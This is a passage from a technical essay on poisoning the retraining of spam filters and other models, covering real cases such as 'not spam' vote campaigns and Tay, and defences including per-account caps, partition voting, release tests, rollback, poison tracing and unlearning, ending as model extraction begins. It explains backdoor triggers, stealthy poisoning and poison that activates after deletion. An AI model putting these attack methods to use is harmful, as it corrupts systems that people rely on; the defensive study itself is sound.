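Against Kloft and Laskov's detector, an attacker who controls a small share of the new points fails even with unlimited time, whereas Souly's attacker succeeds with a tiny share as long as there are enough poisoned documents. These results are compatible because honest data counteracts the bad examples only in the detector, where every honest point pulls the moving average back towards the original centre. If a trigger phrase occurs in no honest document, adding a billion more documents without it gives the model no information about what should follow the phrase.

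SpamBayes is somewhere in between. A word's score depends on the number of attack messages relative to the number of honest messages containing that word. The share of wrong examples is still the right measure, but it has to be counted among examples that bear on the same decision. The argument behind Kearns and Li's limit works the same way, because the attacker has to match only the honest examples of one rare kind.

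This suggests that the invented company should measure bad examples as a share of similar messages rather than of the whole training set. Suppose that 40 of the 100,000 training messages mention one supplier, and an attacker adds 100 spam messages that also mention it (invented figures). The attacker has contributed 0.1% of the training set but 71% of the messages about that supplier. Adding another 100,000 messages from other companies would halve the first percentage but leave the second unchanged. The company should therefore count training examples by supplier, by sender and by any phrase that has suddenly become common in one class. If 100 of the 140 messages about a supplier arrived this month from senders the company has never dealt with, an analyst should check them before the filter learns from them.

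## Deciding which new examples may be used for retraining

Spammers have been trying to influence the retraining of large mail filters since at least 2010, mostly by abusing the "not spam" button. In June of that year, Microsoft sued an alleged spammer over unwanted mail to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. One of his associates had argued that the messages weren't spam because many recipients had moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports the suspicion that the defendant had created those recipients' accounts himself. The article covers the filing of the lawsuit, so the accusation had not yet been tested in court.

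Firmer evidence came a year later from *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), which analysed four months of users' votes at a large web mail provider. It found that spammers were using bots to control other people's accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The filter then mistook the spam for legitimate mail, so the spammers could keep sending from the same addresses for longer. The researchers' detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

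Gmail faced the same tactic. Bursztein (2018), who worked at Google, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Only Google has the data to check this first-hand account, and Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the attempts changed what Gmail let through.

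Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a weaker example of poisoning than its fame suggests. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users sent it abusive messages and it began to post similar ones. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the attack catalogue described earlier, lists the case as poisoning and names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers. Microsoft confirmed the offensive posts and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, but PCWorld noted that Microsoft's Peter Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it also learned the phrases it repeated.

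Repeating a phrase on request requires no learning, and the evidence that Tay learned from its users is mostly indirect. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the claim on Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it. MITRE writes that the abuse eventually led Tay to produce inflammatory content towards other users. This suggests that Tay learned from users, but confirming it would require records of how its model or stored data changed.

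In the third well-known case, which MITRE dates to 2020, McAfee's threat research team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a program to produce many variants of a single file and submitted them to VirusTotal within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. Some of them didn't run but were still classified as ransomware.

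An early text of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, goes further, claiming that the samples poisoned the training data for detection models. The flood of variants and their classification don't prove that. Proof would require evidence that a company retrained a model on the samples and that the model then made more mistakes. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no references for the case, so outsiders can't easily check it.

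The 25 newest entries in the July 2026 version of ATLAS, almost all about events of 2025 and 2026, include no incident in which an attacker corrupted a model's retraining. In these entries, "poisoned" mostly means that somebody planted instructions or code in material that an AI system reads or installs. Trend Micro, a security company, submitted an older entry and describes it as a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model hosted in the cloud, but this description doesn't establish that anyone retrained the model on bad examples. The best-documented attacks on retraining are therefore still the voting campaigns against web mail, and a defence should at least cope with those.

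### Recording where each example came from

The invented company can't limit a source's influence unless it knows which examples that source supplied. For each example, it should record who wrote the message, who labelled it, when the message and the label arrived, and every later change to the label. It should also record which version of the filter scored the message and whether an analyst judged it during a flood. MITRE recommends keeping a similar record for whole datasets, covering their sources and all modifications. The company should keep any example it can't trace out of the training set.

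A source's name is not enough to establish that a file is safe to use. In 2025, researchers at the security group Unit 42 showed that an attacker could re-register a deleted publisher name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and put a malicious model at the old address. Software that still used the address would then fetch the attacker's model. The company should therefore store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file it accepts from its data supplier. It can use the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed since then, but not whether the supplier's labels were correct.

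### Limiting what one source can contribute

Suppose the company starts hosting mailboxes for other firms and collects "not spam" reports from their users. (All figures in this example are invented.) In one month, 30,000 genuine accounts send 40,000 reports. An attacker controls another 3,000 accounts and uses each to send 20 reports marking the attacker's own mail as "not spam". The attacker has about 9% of the accounts but supplies 60,000 of the 100,000 reports.

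Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's reports less weight as the user sends more. The table compares both methods. Its figures for the second are based on two assumptions: 20,000 genuine accounts send one report each and 10,000 send two, and each further report from an account counts half as much as the one before.

| Rule (invented figures) | Weight of genuine reports | Weight of hostile reports | Hostile share |
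|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60.0% |
| Halve the weight of each further report | 35,000 | 6,000 | 14.6% |
| Count one report per account | 30,000 | 3,000 | 9.1% |
| One per account, with a track-record rule | 27,000 | 300 | 1.1% |
| The same, if the hostile accounts are hijacked | 27,000 | 2,700 | 9.1% |

Counting only one report per account discards a quarter of the company's genuine reports. Halving the weight of each further report from the same account keeps some of that information and limits the account's total weight to 2. Under either rule, the attacker can gain influence only by getting more accounts. If each account counts once, the attacker would need 45,000 accounts instead of 3,000 to supply 60% of the data again. That is expensive but possible, since Bursztein describes a busy black market in accounts and attributes much of it to limits of this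 kind.

A track-record rule makes new accounts less useful to attackers. The company could count reports only from accounts that are at least three months old and whose earlier reports analysts have mostly confirmed. If this removes 90% of the hostile accounts and 10% of the genuine ones, the hostile share falls to 300 out of 27,300, or 1.1%.

The rule excludes 2,700 hostile accounts and 3,000 genuine users. The genuine users are new employees and customers, people who rarely report anything, and people whose mail the analysts tend to misjudge, perhaps because the analysts can't read the language. The filter probably makes more mistakes on these users' mail than on anyone else's, and without their reports it will keep making them. The company can reduce this problem by sending a sample of the excluded reports to analysts. Any label an analyst confirms can go into the training set, and the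 user who sent the report starts to build a record.

The last row of the table shows that the rule's effect depends on the type of attacker. The accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues studied belonged to real users before spammers took them over. A hijacked account has its owner's good record, so the rule might remove only 10% of the hostile accounts, the same percentage as for genuine ones. The hostile share would then stay at 9.1%.

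A patient attacker can also earn a good record. In September 2025 someone published a software package under the name of Postmark, an email delivery service. According to MITRE, the early versions were legitimate. Once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. This attack used software rather than training data, but it shows why a source with a good record still needs a cap.

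### Waiting, and asking somebody else

Waiting before training on a new example gives the company time to learn more about its source. Suppose the owners or the security team discover 70% of the hijacked accounts during a 14-day wait. Removing the reports from those accounts leaves 810 of the 2,700 hostile reports in the last row, or 2.9% of the total. The delay therefore helps most in the cases where the track-record rule fails.

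Waiting achieves little if nobody looks at the examples in the meantime. In July 2025 an outsider added malicious instructions to the code of an Amazon programming assistant. Amazon released the altered version four days later and took another six days to identify the problem. Waiting also postpones retraining the filter on new kinds of fraud. For an urgent campaign, the company can use the temporary blocking rule described earlier, with an expiry date, while the training examples wait.

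None of these limits stops an attacker who concentrates on one target. Suppose the 300 hostile accounts that survived the track-record rule all vouch for the same fraudulent message. They supply only 1.1% of the month's reports, but hardly any genuine user will mark a fraud as "not spam", so they may supply every such report about that message. The company should therefore seek labels from people who didn't volunteer them, for example by asking 500 randomly chosen account holders to judge the message. Since the attacker holds 9.1% of all accounts, it would control about 45 of the 500 answers.

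An analyst's verdict or a bank's confirmation that a payment was fraudulent can also serve as an independent label. The current filter's verdict can't be used this way, because the reports are supposed to correct its mistakes. Bursztein advises checking that user feedback is authentic and combining it with other signals before it triggers a penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from fake reports must have sent them. Attackers sometimes boost innocent people's content to get those people punished, so an attacker might vouch for a supplier's invoices in the hope that the company will block the supplier.

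Analysts should also check some of the accepted examples, but a simple random sample is a poor way to find a small attack. If 1.1% of the 27,300 reports are hostile, 200 reports drawn at random contain about two hostile ones on average and have an 11% chance of containing none. Grouping the reports by message and reading one from each of the largest groups works better. The 300 reports about the fraudulent message would then stand out, and an analyst would need to read that message only once.

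Reading the examples won't reveal clean-label poisoning, however. To catch that, the company has to measure what each example does to the filter.

### Reject On Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues followed their attacks on SpamBayes with a defence that they called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without a candidate message and compares the results:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from an existing pool as a training set *T*, and another 50 as a validation set *V*, on which to measure errors.
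2. Train one filter on *T* and another on *T* plus the candidate *Q*.
3. Count how many more messages in *V* the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws and average the five differences.
5. Reject *Q* if the average harm is too large.

If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the number of errors on the *i*th validation set, the average harm is

$$\text{harm}(Q) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[e_i(T_i \cup \{Q\}) - e_i(T_i)\right]$$

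The training sets are tiny so that one message can have a visible effect. In a set of 10,000, a single bad message would do too little harm to distinguish from the random differences between draws.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. About 25 of the 50 validation messages were legitimate. Every attack message reduced the number of these that the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values, say 5.5, would have rejected all the attack messages and none of the ordinary spam.

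The researchers call these experiments preliminary. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 is also less reassuring than a perfect score suggests, because an ordinary spam message can considerably harm such a small filter. With 100,000 candidates instead of 120, some non-attack messages would probably exceed the rejection threshold.

The method failed against the focused attack because the validation set comes from old mail and doesn't contain the future message that the attacker wants blocked. The invented company could include recent mail from each important supplier in *V*, which should help if the target resembles that supplier's earlier messages but would not help with a new supplier. The method also checks each candidate separately, so an attacker might spread the damage over many messages that each stay below the cut-off, which Nelson and colleagues did not test.

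Testing 100,000 candidates requires 500,000 small training runs, even if the company reuses the same five training sets. That is practical for a filter that only counts words but not for a large neural network. The company could avoid most of these runs by testing one message from each group of similar ones, or by testing only messages from sources with a short record.

The same paper describes an alternative that accepts every example and adjusts the filter's thresholds afterwards. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so higher thresholds might still separate them. The researchers trained SpamBayes on half the data and used the scores of the other half to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, SpamBayes never classified legitimate mail as spam. But it labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training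 data, so users would still have had to sort the spam themselves.

### Removing unusual examples

Data sanitisation, a method that needs less computation, discards training examples that look unlike the rest of their class. A program might measure how far each example lies from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours, and remove the most distant ones. This can stop crude attacks, such as the very long dictionary messages used against SpamBayes.

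An attacker who knows about the check can work around it. Suppose the program removes any message whose five nearest neighbours are too far away. If the attacker sends 100 nearly identical messages, each has 99 close neighbours, and all 100 pass. Checks based on an average have a related weakness, because the program computes the average from data that include the attacker's examples.

Pang Wei Koh, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang designed attacks that placed poisoned examples close together, chosen to do as much damage as possible while still passing the checks. These attacks got past several common kinds of outlier removal. A sanitisation method that stops older attacks may therefore still be unsafe, because those attacks weren't designed to avoid it.

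Outlier removal also discards legitimate examples of new kinds of messages. When a supplier changes its invoice format, the first new invoices are outliers, but they are also the most useful examples for retraining the filter. The company should send unusual messages to an analyst instead of deleting them. It could also limit the effect of extreme values without discarding them, as ANTIDOTE does.

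### Voting among separately trained classifiers

All the methods so far depend on recognising bad examples, and an attacker may find some that they miss. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposes a defence that doesn't need to recognise them. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part and combines their predictions by voting.

A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to a part. The formula uses only the example itself, so adding an example can't move the others to a different part. Suppose the company splits its 100,000 training examples into 50 parts of about 2,000. For one message, 40 of the 50 classifiers vote "harmless" and 10 vote "malicious".

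If an attacker adds one example, it goes into one part and can change at most one vote. Each changed vote takes one from the majority and gives one to the minority, so the lead shrinks by two. After 14 added examples the vote is at worst 26 to 24, and the message still counts as harmless. A fifteenth could produce a tie at 25, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. If *n*<sub>1</sub> votes go to the winner and *n*<sub>2</sub> to the runner-up, and ties go against the winner, the number of examples the result can withstand is

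$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Researchers call this number a certificate. It is valid whatever the added examples contain, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing how the defence works. The same number applies to removed examples. A rewritten example counts as two changes, because the hash function may assign the new version to a different part, so the 40 to 10 vote is only guaranteed to survive 7 rewritten examples. A changed label also counts as two changes, unless the hash function ignores labels, in which case the vote is guaranteed to survive 14 changed labels.

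According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool the classifiers without any poisoning. The answer can still be wrong, because the certificate also protects mistakes that clean data would have caused, such as 40 classifiers passing a fraud.

In Levine and Feizi's tests, the classifications of at least half the test images could withstand the addition or removal of over 500 training images on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The number was nine on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of objects and animals, and 20 on a set of German traffic signs. The protection therefore depends heavily on how much each classifier can learn from a small part of the data.

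They also designed a version to defend against attackers who can change only labels. Each classifier learns from all the images but sees only the labels in its own part of the training set. On MNIST, the classifications of at least half of the test images withstood more than 600 changed labels, or 1% of the training set. Accuracy was over 93%, whereas ordinary neural networks routinely exceed 99% on these digits. This version assumes that the data, apart from the labels, are trustworthy, which is wrong for a mail filter because outsiders write the messages.

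For the invented company, accuracy would fall most on rare kinds of mail. If 40 of the 100,000 training messages mention a certain supplier, about 22 of the 50 classifiers would be trained on none of them. Those 22 would have to classify the supplier's invoices by their general appearance, and the vote might be close or wrong even without an attacker.

Splitting the training data into more parts makes the certificates stronger but each classifier weaker. To withstand the 300 hostile reports left in the earlier example, the company would need a lead of more than 600 votes. With 1,000 parts, a vote of 801 to 199 would be enough, but each classifier would learn from only about 100 messages.

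The extra computation comes mainly after training. Training 50 classifiers on 2,000 examples each takes about as much work as training one on 100,000, if the work grows in proportion to the data. But all 50 classifiers must evaluate every incoming message, so a million messages a day require 50 million evaluations. In the version for changed labels, training also takes much more computation, because all 50 classifiers process the whole dataset. Training must also give exactly the same result each time it runs on the same examples, or a vote could change for reasons unrelated to the attacker.

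Later methods, such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), extend this scheme, but there may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to judge an input correctly, a training set of *N* can withstand only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, within a constant factor. If the filter needs 2,000 clean examples, the limit for a training set of 100,000 is around 50 poisoned ones. A unanimous vote of 50 classifiers can withstand about half that many, so voting is close to the best possible if the conjecture, which nobody has proved in general, is true.

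The method can protect the company better if examples are assigned to parts by source instead of by message. All the examples from one account then go into the same part, so the certificate covers a number of hostile accounts, however many messages each one sends. The difference is greatest for the data supplier, which provides 30% of the examples. A dishonest supplier could influence every vote if the hash function spread its examples across all 50 parts. Putting them all in one part limits the supplier to one vote out of 50, but the other 49 classifiers then have to learn without its data.

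## Testing a retrained model and undoing a bad update

Some hostile examples will probably get past every check on the training data, so the example company should also test each retrained filter before using it. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain call for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model (NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, 2025).

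### A test set that outsiders can't influence

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a classifier must label correctly before its release. A company testing a mail filter can control which messages go into this collection and who labels them, even though outsiders wrote all the messages. It should draw the messages at random from its mail, cap the number from any one sender, and have analysts label them without seeing the filter's classification or any user's report. The training data must not contain these messages or close copies of them, because training on them would inflate the filter's test score.

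A retrained filter can pass the test with some errors, since the filter normally flags one harmless message in a thousand. But the company could keep a short list of perhaps 500 messages on which any mistake blocks the release, such as invoices from its main suppliers and frauds that have already cost it money. It could measure error rates on a much larger set. It should add new messages to both sets as mail changes but keep the old batches unchanged, so that it can compare this year's filter with last year's on the same mail.

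### How many messages the test needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.10% to *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.15% (invented figures, like all those for the filter). It tests the new filter on *n* harmless messages and rejects it if the number of false positives reaches a limit. The company accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a filter that is no worse than before, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting one whose rate has risen to 0.15%.

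The number of false positives varies around *np* with a standard deviation of about √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For a 5% risk, the limit has to lie 1.645 standard deviations above *np*<sub>0</sub>. For an 80% chance of detection, it has to lie 0.842 standard deviations below *np*<sub>1</sub>. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 28{,}600$$

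An unchanged filter would wrongly flag about 29 of these messages, and the worse one would wrongly flag about 43. The company rejects the filter if it wrongly flags 38 or more.

Smaller changes take far more messages to detect, about 640,000 for a rise to 0.11%. Missed attacks are easier to measure because they are more common among malicious messages. About 150 malicious messages are enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 90%, with the same risks of error.

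The formula assumes that the company knows the old rate and that the messages are independent, so a newsletter that reached 30 employees should count once. If the company has to estimate the old rate from a separate sample, it needs about 62,000 messages for each filter. It's better to run both filters on the same messages and look only at the ones they disagree about. Suppose the old filter flags 29 messages and the new one flags the same 29 plus 14 others. If each filter were equally likely to be the one that flags a disputed message, the new filter would flag all 14 about once in 16,000 times.

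A failed test should lead to an investigation. If the engineers just retrain until some version passes, a filter whose true rate has reached 0.15% has a 20% chance of passing each time, and a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

### Separate results for each sender

Suppose a supplier sends one in 10,000 of the company's harmless messages, or about 100 a day. The test set of 28,600 messages contains about three from this supplier. If poisoning makes the new filter block all of the supplier's mail, the expected number of false positives rises from 28.6 to 31.5, and the filter still has about an 86% chance of passing the test.

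The company could instead test ten messages from each of its 10,000 most important senders. With an ordinary error rate of 0.1%, about 100 of these senders would have at least one message flagged, too many to investigate for every release. If the company investigates only senders with two or more flagged messages, it should get about one false alarm every two releases. It would still have about a 90% chance of catching a filter that blocks a third of one sender's mail. In practice, one sender's messages resemble each other, so mistakes come in clusters, and it helps to check whether the previous filter made the same ones.

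Results by message type are also useful, because an attack on every message that mentions a certain product may affect 50 senders only slightly. The effect would show up in the results for product invoices but not in those for any single sender.

### A trial on live mail

Bursztein also suggests comparing the new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, a method known as a dark launch. The new filter scores all incoming mail while the old one still controls delivery. Suppose that, out of a day's million messages, the new filter flags 350 that the old one passes and passes 250 that the old one flags. If the new filter wrongly flags mail from the supplier above, about 100 of the 350 will have the same sender, and an analyst who groups the list by sender will see this at once. The other 250 are also worth checking, because they would include any fraud that the old filter caught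 and a poisoned one would let through.

This trial is much better than the test set at finding damage to small senders, but it can only find damage that affects mail arriving during the trial. Neither the trial nor the test set will reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody has sent yet.

Next, the company can let the new filter decide for 1% of recipients, chosen at random, then for 10% and finally for everyone. In the early stages, few employees receive any fraud the filter misses. Employees can also spot mistakes that analysts can't, such as a blocked invoice they were expecting. At 1%, about ten false positives a day are normal. If the company returns everyone to the old filter after a day with 20 or more, a new filter with the normal false-positive rate would trigger this rule on about 0.3% of days, and one with triple the rate would trigger it on 98%. A filter with double the rate would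 trigger it on only 53% of days, so the first stage mainly protects against large failures.

The company should write down the stopping rule before the release, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. But an attacker who prefers the old filter could try to trigger the rule by flooding the system or filing false complaints. The rule is harder to abuse if the company runs both filters on the same mail and counts only confirmed mistakes that the new filter makes and the old one doesn't.

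### Telling an attack from ordinary change

According to NSA, CISA, FBI, ASD's ACSC, NCSC-NZ and NCSC-UK, gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, meaning ordinary change in the data, while abrupt and dramatic changes suggest an attack. I would not rely on this rule of thumb in either direction. The agencies' own examples of drift include a merger and a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, both of which can happen overnight, and an attacker who has read about gradual poisoning will avoid abrupt changes.

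Asking where the change came from is more useful. If a supplier has adopted a new invoice format, it can confirm this by telephone, and the format will appear in mail from its established addresses. If the change seems to come from a group of unfamiliar senders instead, the company can retrain the model once without their messages. If the change then disappears, those messages caused it, but somebody still has to judge whether they were hostile or just new.

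Comparing each filter only with its predecessor misses slow poisoning. Suppose an attacker raises the false-positive rate from 0.10% by 0.005 percentage points a month. In a 28,600-message test against the previous month's rate, each new filter has at most about a 9% chance of failing, only slightly more than the 5% chance for an unchanged filter. After a year the rate is 0.16%, and the filter would fail the same test against the original rate about 89% of the time.

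The company should therefore keep an older filter that it never retrains, and run it beside the current one. The two will disagree more every month even without an attack, so the number of disagreements is weak evidence, and analysts have to read a sample of them, grouped by sender. Scores can give an earlier warning than labels. If a supplier's average score on the same stored invoices rises from 0.20 to 0.35 to 0.50 over three releases, the filter is moving towards blocking them, even though it hasn't blocked one yet. The older filter may itself have learned from hostile examples, so keeping two or three from different years is safer.

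### Going back to an earlier version

If a bad filter is already in use, the quickest fix is to restore an older one, which engineers call a rollback. Bursztein advises teams to know in advance whom to call and to have a way to delay or halt processing while they debug a classifier. For email, a half-hour delay is usually tolerable.

Last month's filter may be the wrong one to restore. If hostile examples entered the training data in March and nobody noticed until June, the filters released in between were trained on them too. The team should run every stored version on the misclassified messages and restore the newest one that classifies them correctly. That version won't have been trained on the latest frauds, so the company should keep its current blocking rules in force.

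A rollback also leaves the training data unchanged, so the next retraining would bring the problem back. The damage may have spread, because analysts and users have been correcting a bad filter's decisions since March. If the company treated the filter's uncontested flags as labels during that time, it has to remove those too.

### Tracing the examples responsible

Finding the cause is fairly easy in a filter that only counts words. An analyst looks up which words gave the blocked invoice its high score, then which training messages contain them. This is harder in a neural network, where every example affects many parameters at once.

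Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method for neural networks that starts from a single misclassified input:

1. Estimate how each training example affects the parameters of the model's final layer, and divide the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
2. Adjust a copy of the model so that it no longer has an opinion about the examples in one cluster but still classifies the rest correctly.
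3. Give the copy the misclassified input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that cluster was not responsible, and the search can drop it.
4. Divide the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing left to drop.

The third step gave a clear signal. In one test on small photographs, the model's loss for the wrong answer was 0.09 (a low loss means high confidence in that answer). The loss fell to 0.02 without an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 without a poisoned one.

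Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. On average, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The test closest to a mail filter used a malware classifier with 600,000 training examples, and the search took about an hour on one machine. The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have mattered little. In a face-recognition test, removing them from the attack lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned examples at random lowered it by 1.02%.

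An attacker who knew the method could make tracing somewhat harder by adding examples that blur the boundary between clusters. In the face-recognition test where this worked best, precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.8% to 21%.

These results assume that the defender has the complete training set, the model, the training software and the exact input that went wrong. The attacks with changed labels also poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than an outside sender could expect to poison at the invented company. The method traces only the attack that somebody noticed, so if the same account planted examples for a second attack, the company will find them only by checking everything else from that account.

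Companies that train a shared model without pooling their data (federated learning) can't search all the examples centrally. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that looks for the participants responsible for a poisoning attack.

### Retraining without the bad examples

Once the company has found the hostile examples, it can delete them and train again from scratch. This removes their influence completely if the company found all of them. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that any poisoned examples left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model.

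If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the defender found 75% of them, 250 would remain, which was enough for a working backdoor in the language-model experiments described earlier. If the defender found 96.8%, as Shan and colleagues did in their least favourable cases, 32 would remain.

Some designs make it easy to remove the effect of a training example exactly. A word-counting filter can subtract a message's words from its totals, which leaves it the same as if it had never been trained on that message. In the voting scheme described earlier, the company has to retrain only the classifiers whose share of the training data contained the bad examples. Fully retraining a single large neural network may take weeks, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

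### Unlearning as a shortcut

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model to behave roughly as if it had never seen certain examples. Researchers developed it largely for privacy requests, but it would also be convenient after a poisoning attack. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions. Each received the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model used to judge film reviews.

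No method matched retraining from scratch against every attack. Poisoning 1,250 of 50,000 training images to cause general errors left the image classifier with 69.6% accuracy. Retraining from scratch raised this to 89.2%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, but typically failed against targeted attacks. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples helped against targeted attacks on the image classifier but failed on GPT-2. Against the general attack, it reduced the image classifier's accuracy to chance.

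Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked only on simpler models. Poisoned examples seem to move a model further than ordinary ones do, so a little extra training can't bring it back. Poisoned examples also seem to move the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect, in which case more training on clean data won't help much either.

The standard check for unlearning was also misleading. It uses the model's answers to estimate whether an example was in the training data, and most methods looked successful by that measure. A company that uses unlearning should instead retest the filter with the invoice or trigger that caused the original failure, to see whether it still fails.

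Later results are only partly better. *MUBox* (2025) also gave the unlearning methods a full list of poisoned examples, and found that most of them neutralised backdoors while some failed on flipped labels. Its results may differ from those of Pawelczyk and colleagues because it used conspicuous triggers with changed labels, while they used subtler attacks. Assuming a full list is also optimistic. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for incomplete lists, and it reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the method they built on.

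In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) describe a way to repair a model when its training data no longer exist. They collect a few examples with the same kind of corruption, train the model on them briefly to make the fault worse, and then shift its parameters in the opposite direction. The defender needs a good idea of what the corruption looked like, and a company that has just discovered one strange misclassification may not have that.

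An attacker can also exploit the removal of training data. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker asks the company to delete the second group, for instance as a privacy request. Retraining without that group would then activate the poison. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports that poison activated strongly after several unlearning algorithms were applied, in tests on two image datasets. A filter therefore needs the full release test after a deletion too, and a request to delete many examples from one source is a reason to check what else that source supplied.

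The invented company trains on only 100,000 messages a month, so it can probably retrain its model in full and doesn't need approximate unlearning. An operator of a much larger model could use unlearning as a stopgap while it retrains.

### What to store before anything goes wrong

None of these remedies works if the company has thrown away what it needs.

| Remedy | What the company must have kept |
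|---|---|
| Rollback | Every released filter, with its thresholds, blocking rules and exceptions, and the software that turns messages into features |
| Tracing | The exact training set for each release, the origin of each example, and the misclassified message as it arrived |
| Retraining | Training software, settings, random seeds, and the history of every label |
| Testing the result | The protected test sets, the reference filters, and each release's scores |

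An attacker or insider who can edit these records can hide the cause. The security agencies recommend a cryptographically signed database that lets people add entries but not change old ones. The training software should verify the database's certificate before each run and stop if the check fails, so that somebody can audit the data.

Storing the training messages costs little. At an invented average of 100 kilobytes per message, a month's training set takes up 10 gigabytes. Privacy is the harder constraint, because the messages contain personal data that the company may have to delete. Keeping only a fingerprint of each message doesn't help, because the company can't retrain on fingerprints. If the company deletes mail after six months, it can't fully trace an attack that began a year ago, so it should plan to fall back on an older filter and newly labelled mail.

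The team should also rehearse rollbacks. Twice a year, it can restore an old release on a spare machine and compare its test-set scores with the original ones. If the scores differ, something is missing, perhaps a threshold or an old version of the software that unpacks attachments.

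## Estimating how closely a model can be copied through queries

Careful retraining does not stop the invented company's customer from copying the filter. The customer can submit 10,000 messages a day and gets a label and a score for each. How much the customer can learn from those answers depends on the type of model, the detail in each answer, the number of queries and what the customer wants the copy for.

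### Accurate, faithful and equivalent copies

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence as goals of model extraction. For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the original's label, *g*(*x*) the copy's label and *y* the correct label. Accuracy is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *y* for a typical input, and fidelity is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the original for every possible input, even those that would never occur in practice.

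A copy can give the same answers as the original model but have different parameters. In many neural networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged. An attacker can't distinguish between such versions through queries, and so can recover at most a set of parameters that behaves identically.

A competitor who wants to sell a mail filter mainly needs accuracy. Copying saves the cost of collecting and labelling mail, but the competitor would rather not reproduce the hypothetical filter's failure to catch 50 malicious messages a day. Someone planning to send malicious mail wants to find those misses, so fidelity matters more to them. An equivalent copy would serve both, and its owner could also inspect its internal workings. Jagielski and colleagues altered images to fool their near-exact copies of small networks, and those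 images fooled the originals every time.

But an attacker may succeed with a much less exact copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes other researchers' work in which inputs designed to fool a copy usually fooled the original too, although the two models agreed on only about 80% of inputs.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a common type of classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant (the intercept) and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a tiny filter has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.5 (invented values). Its score is

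$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)}}$$

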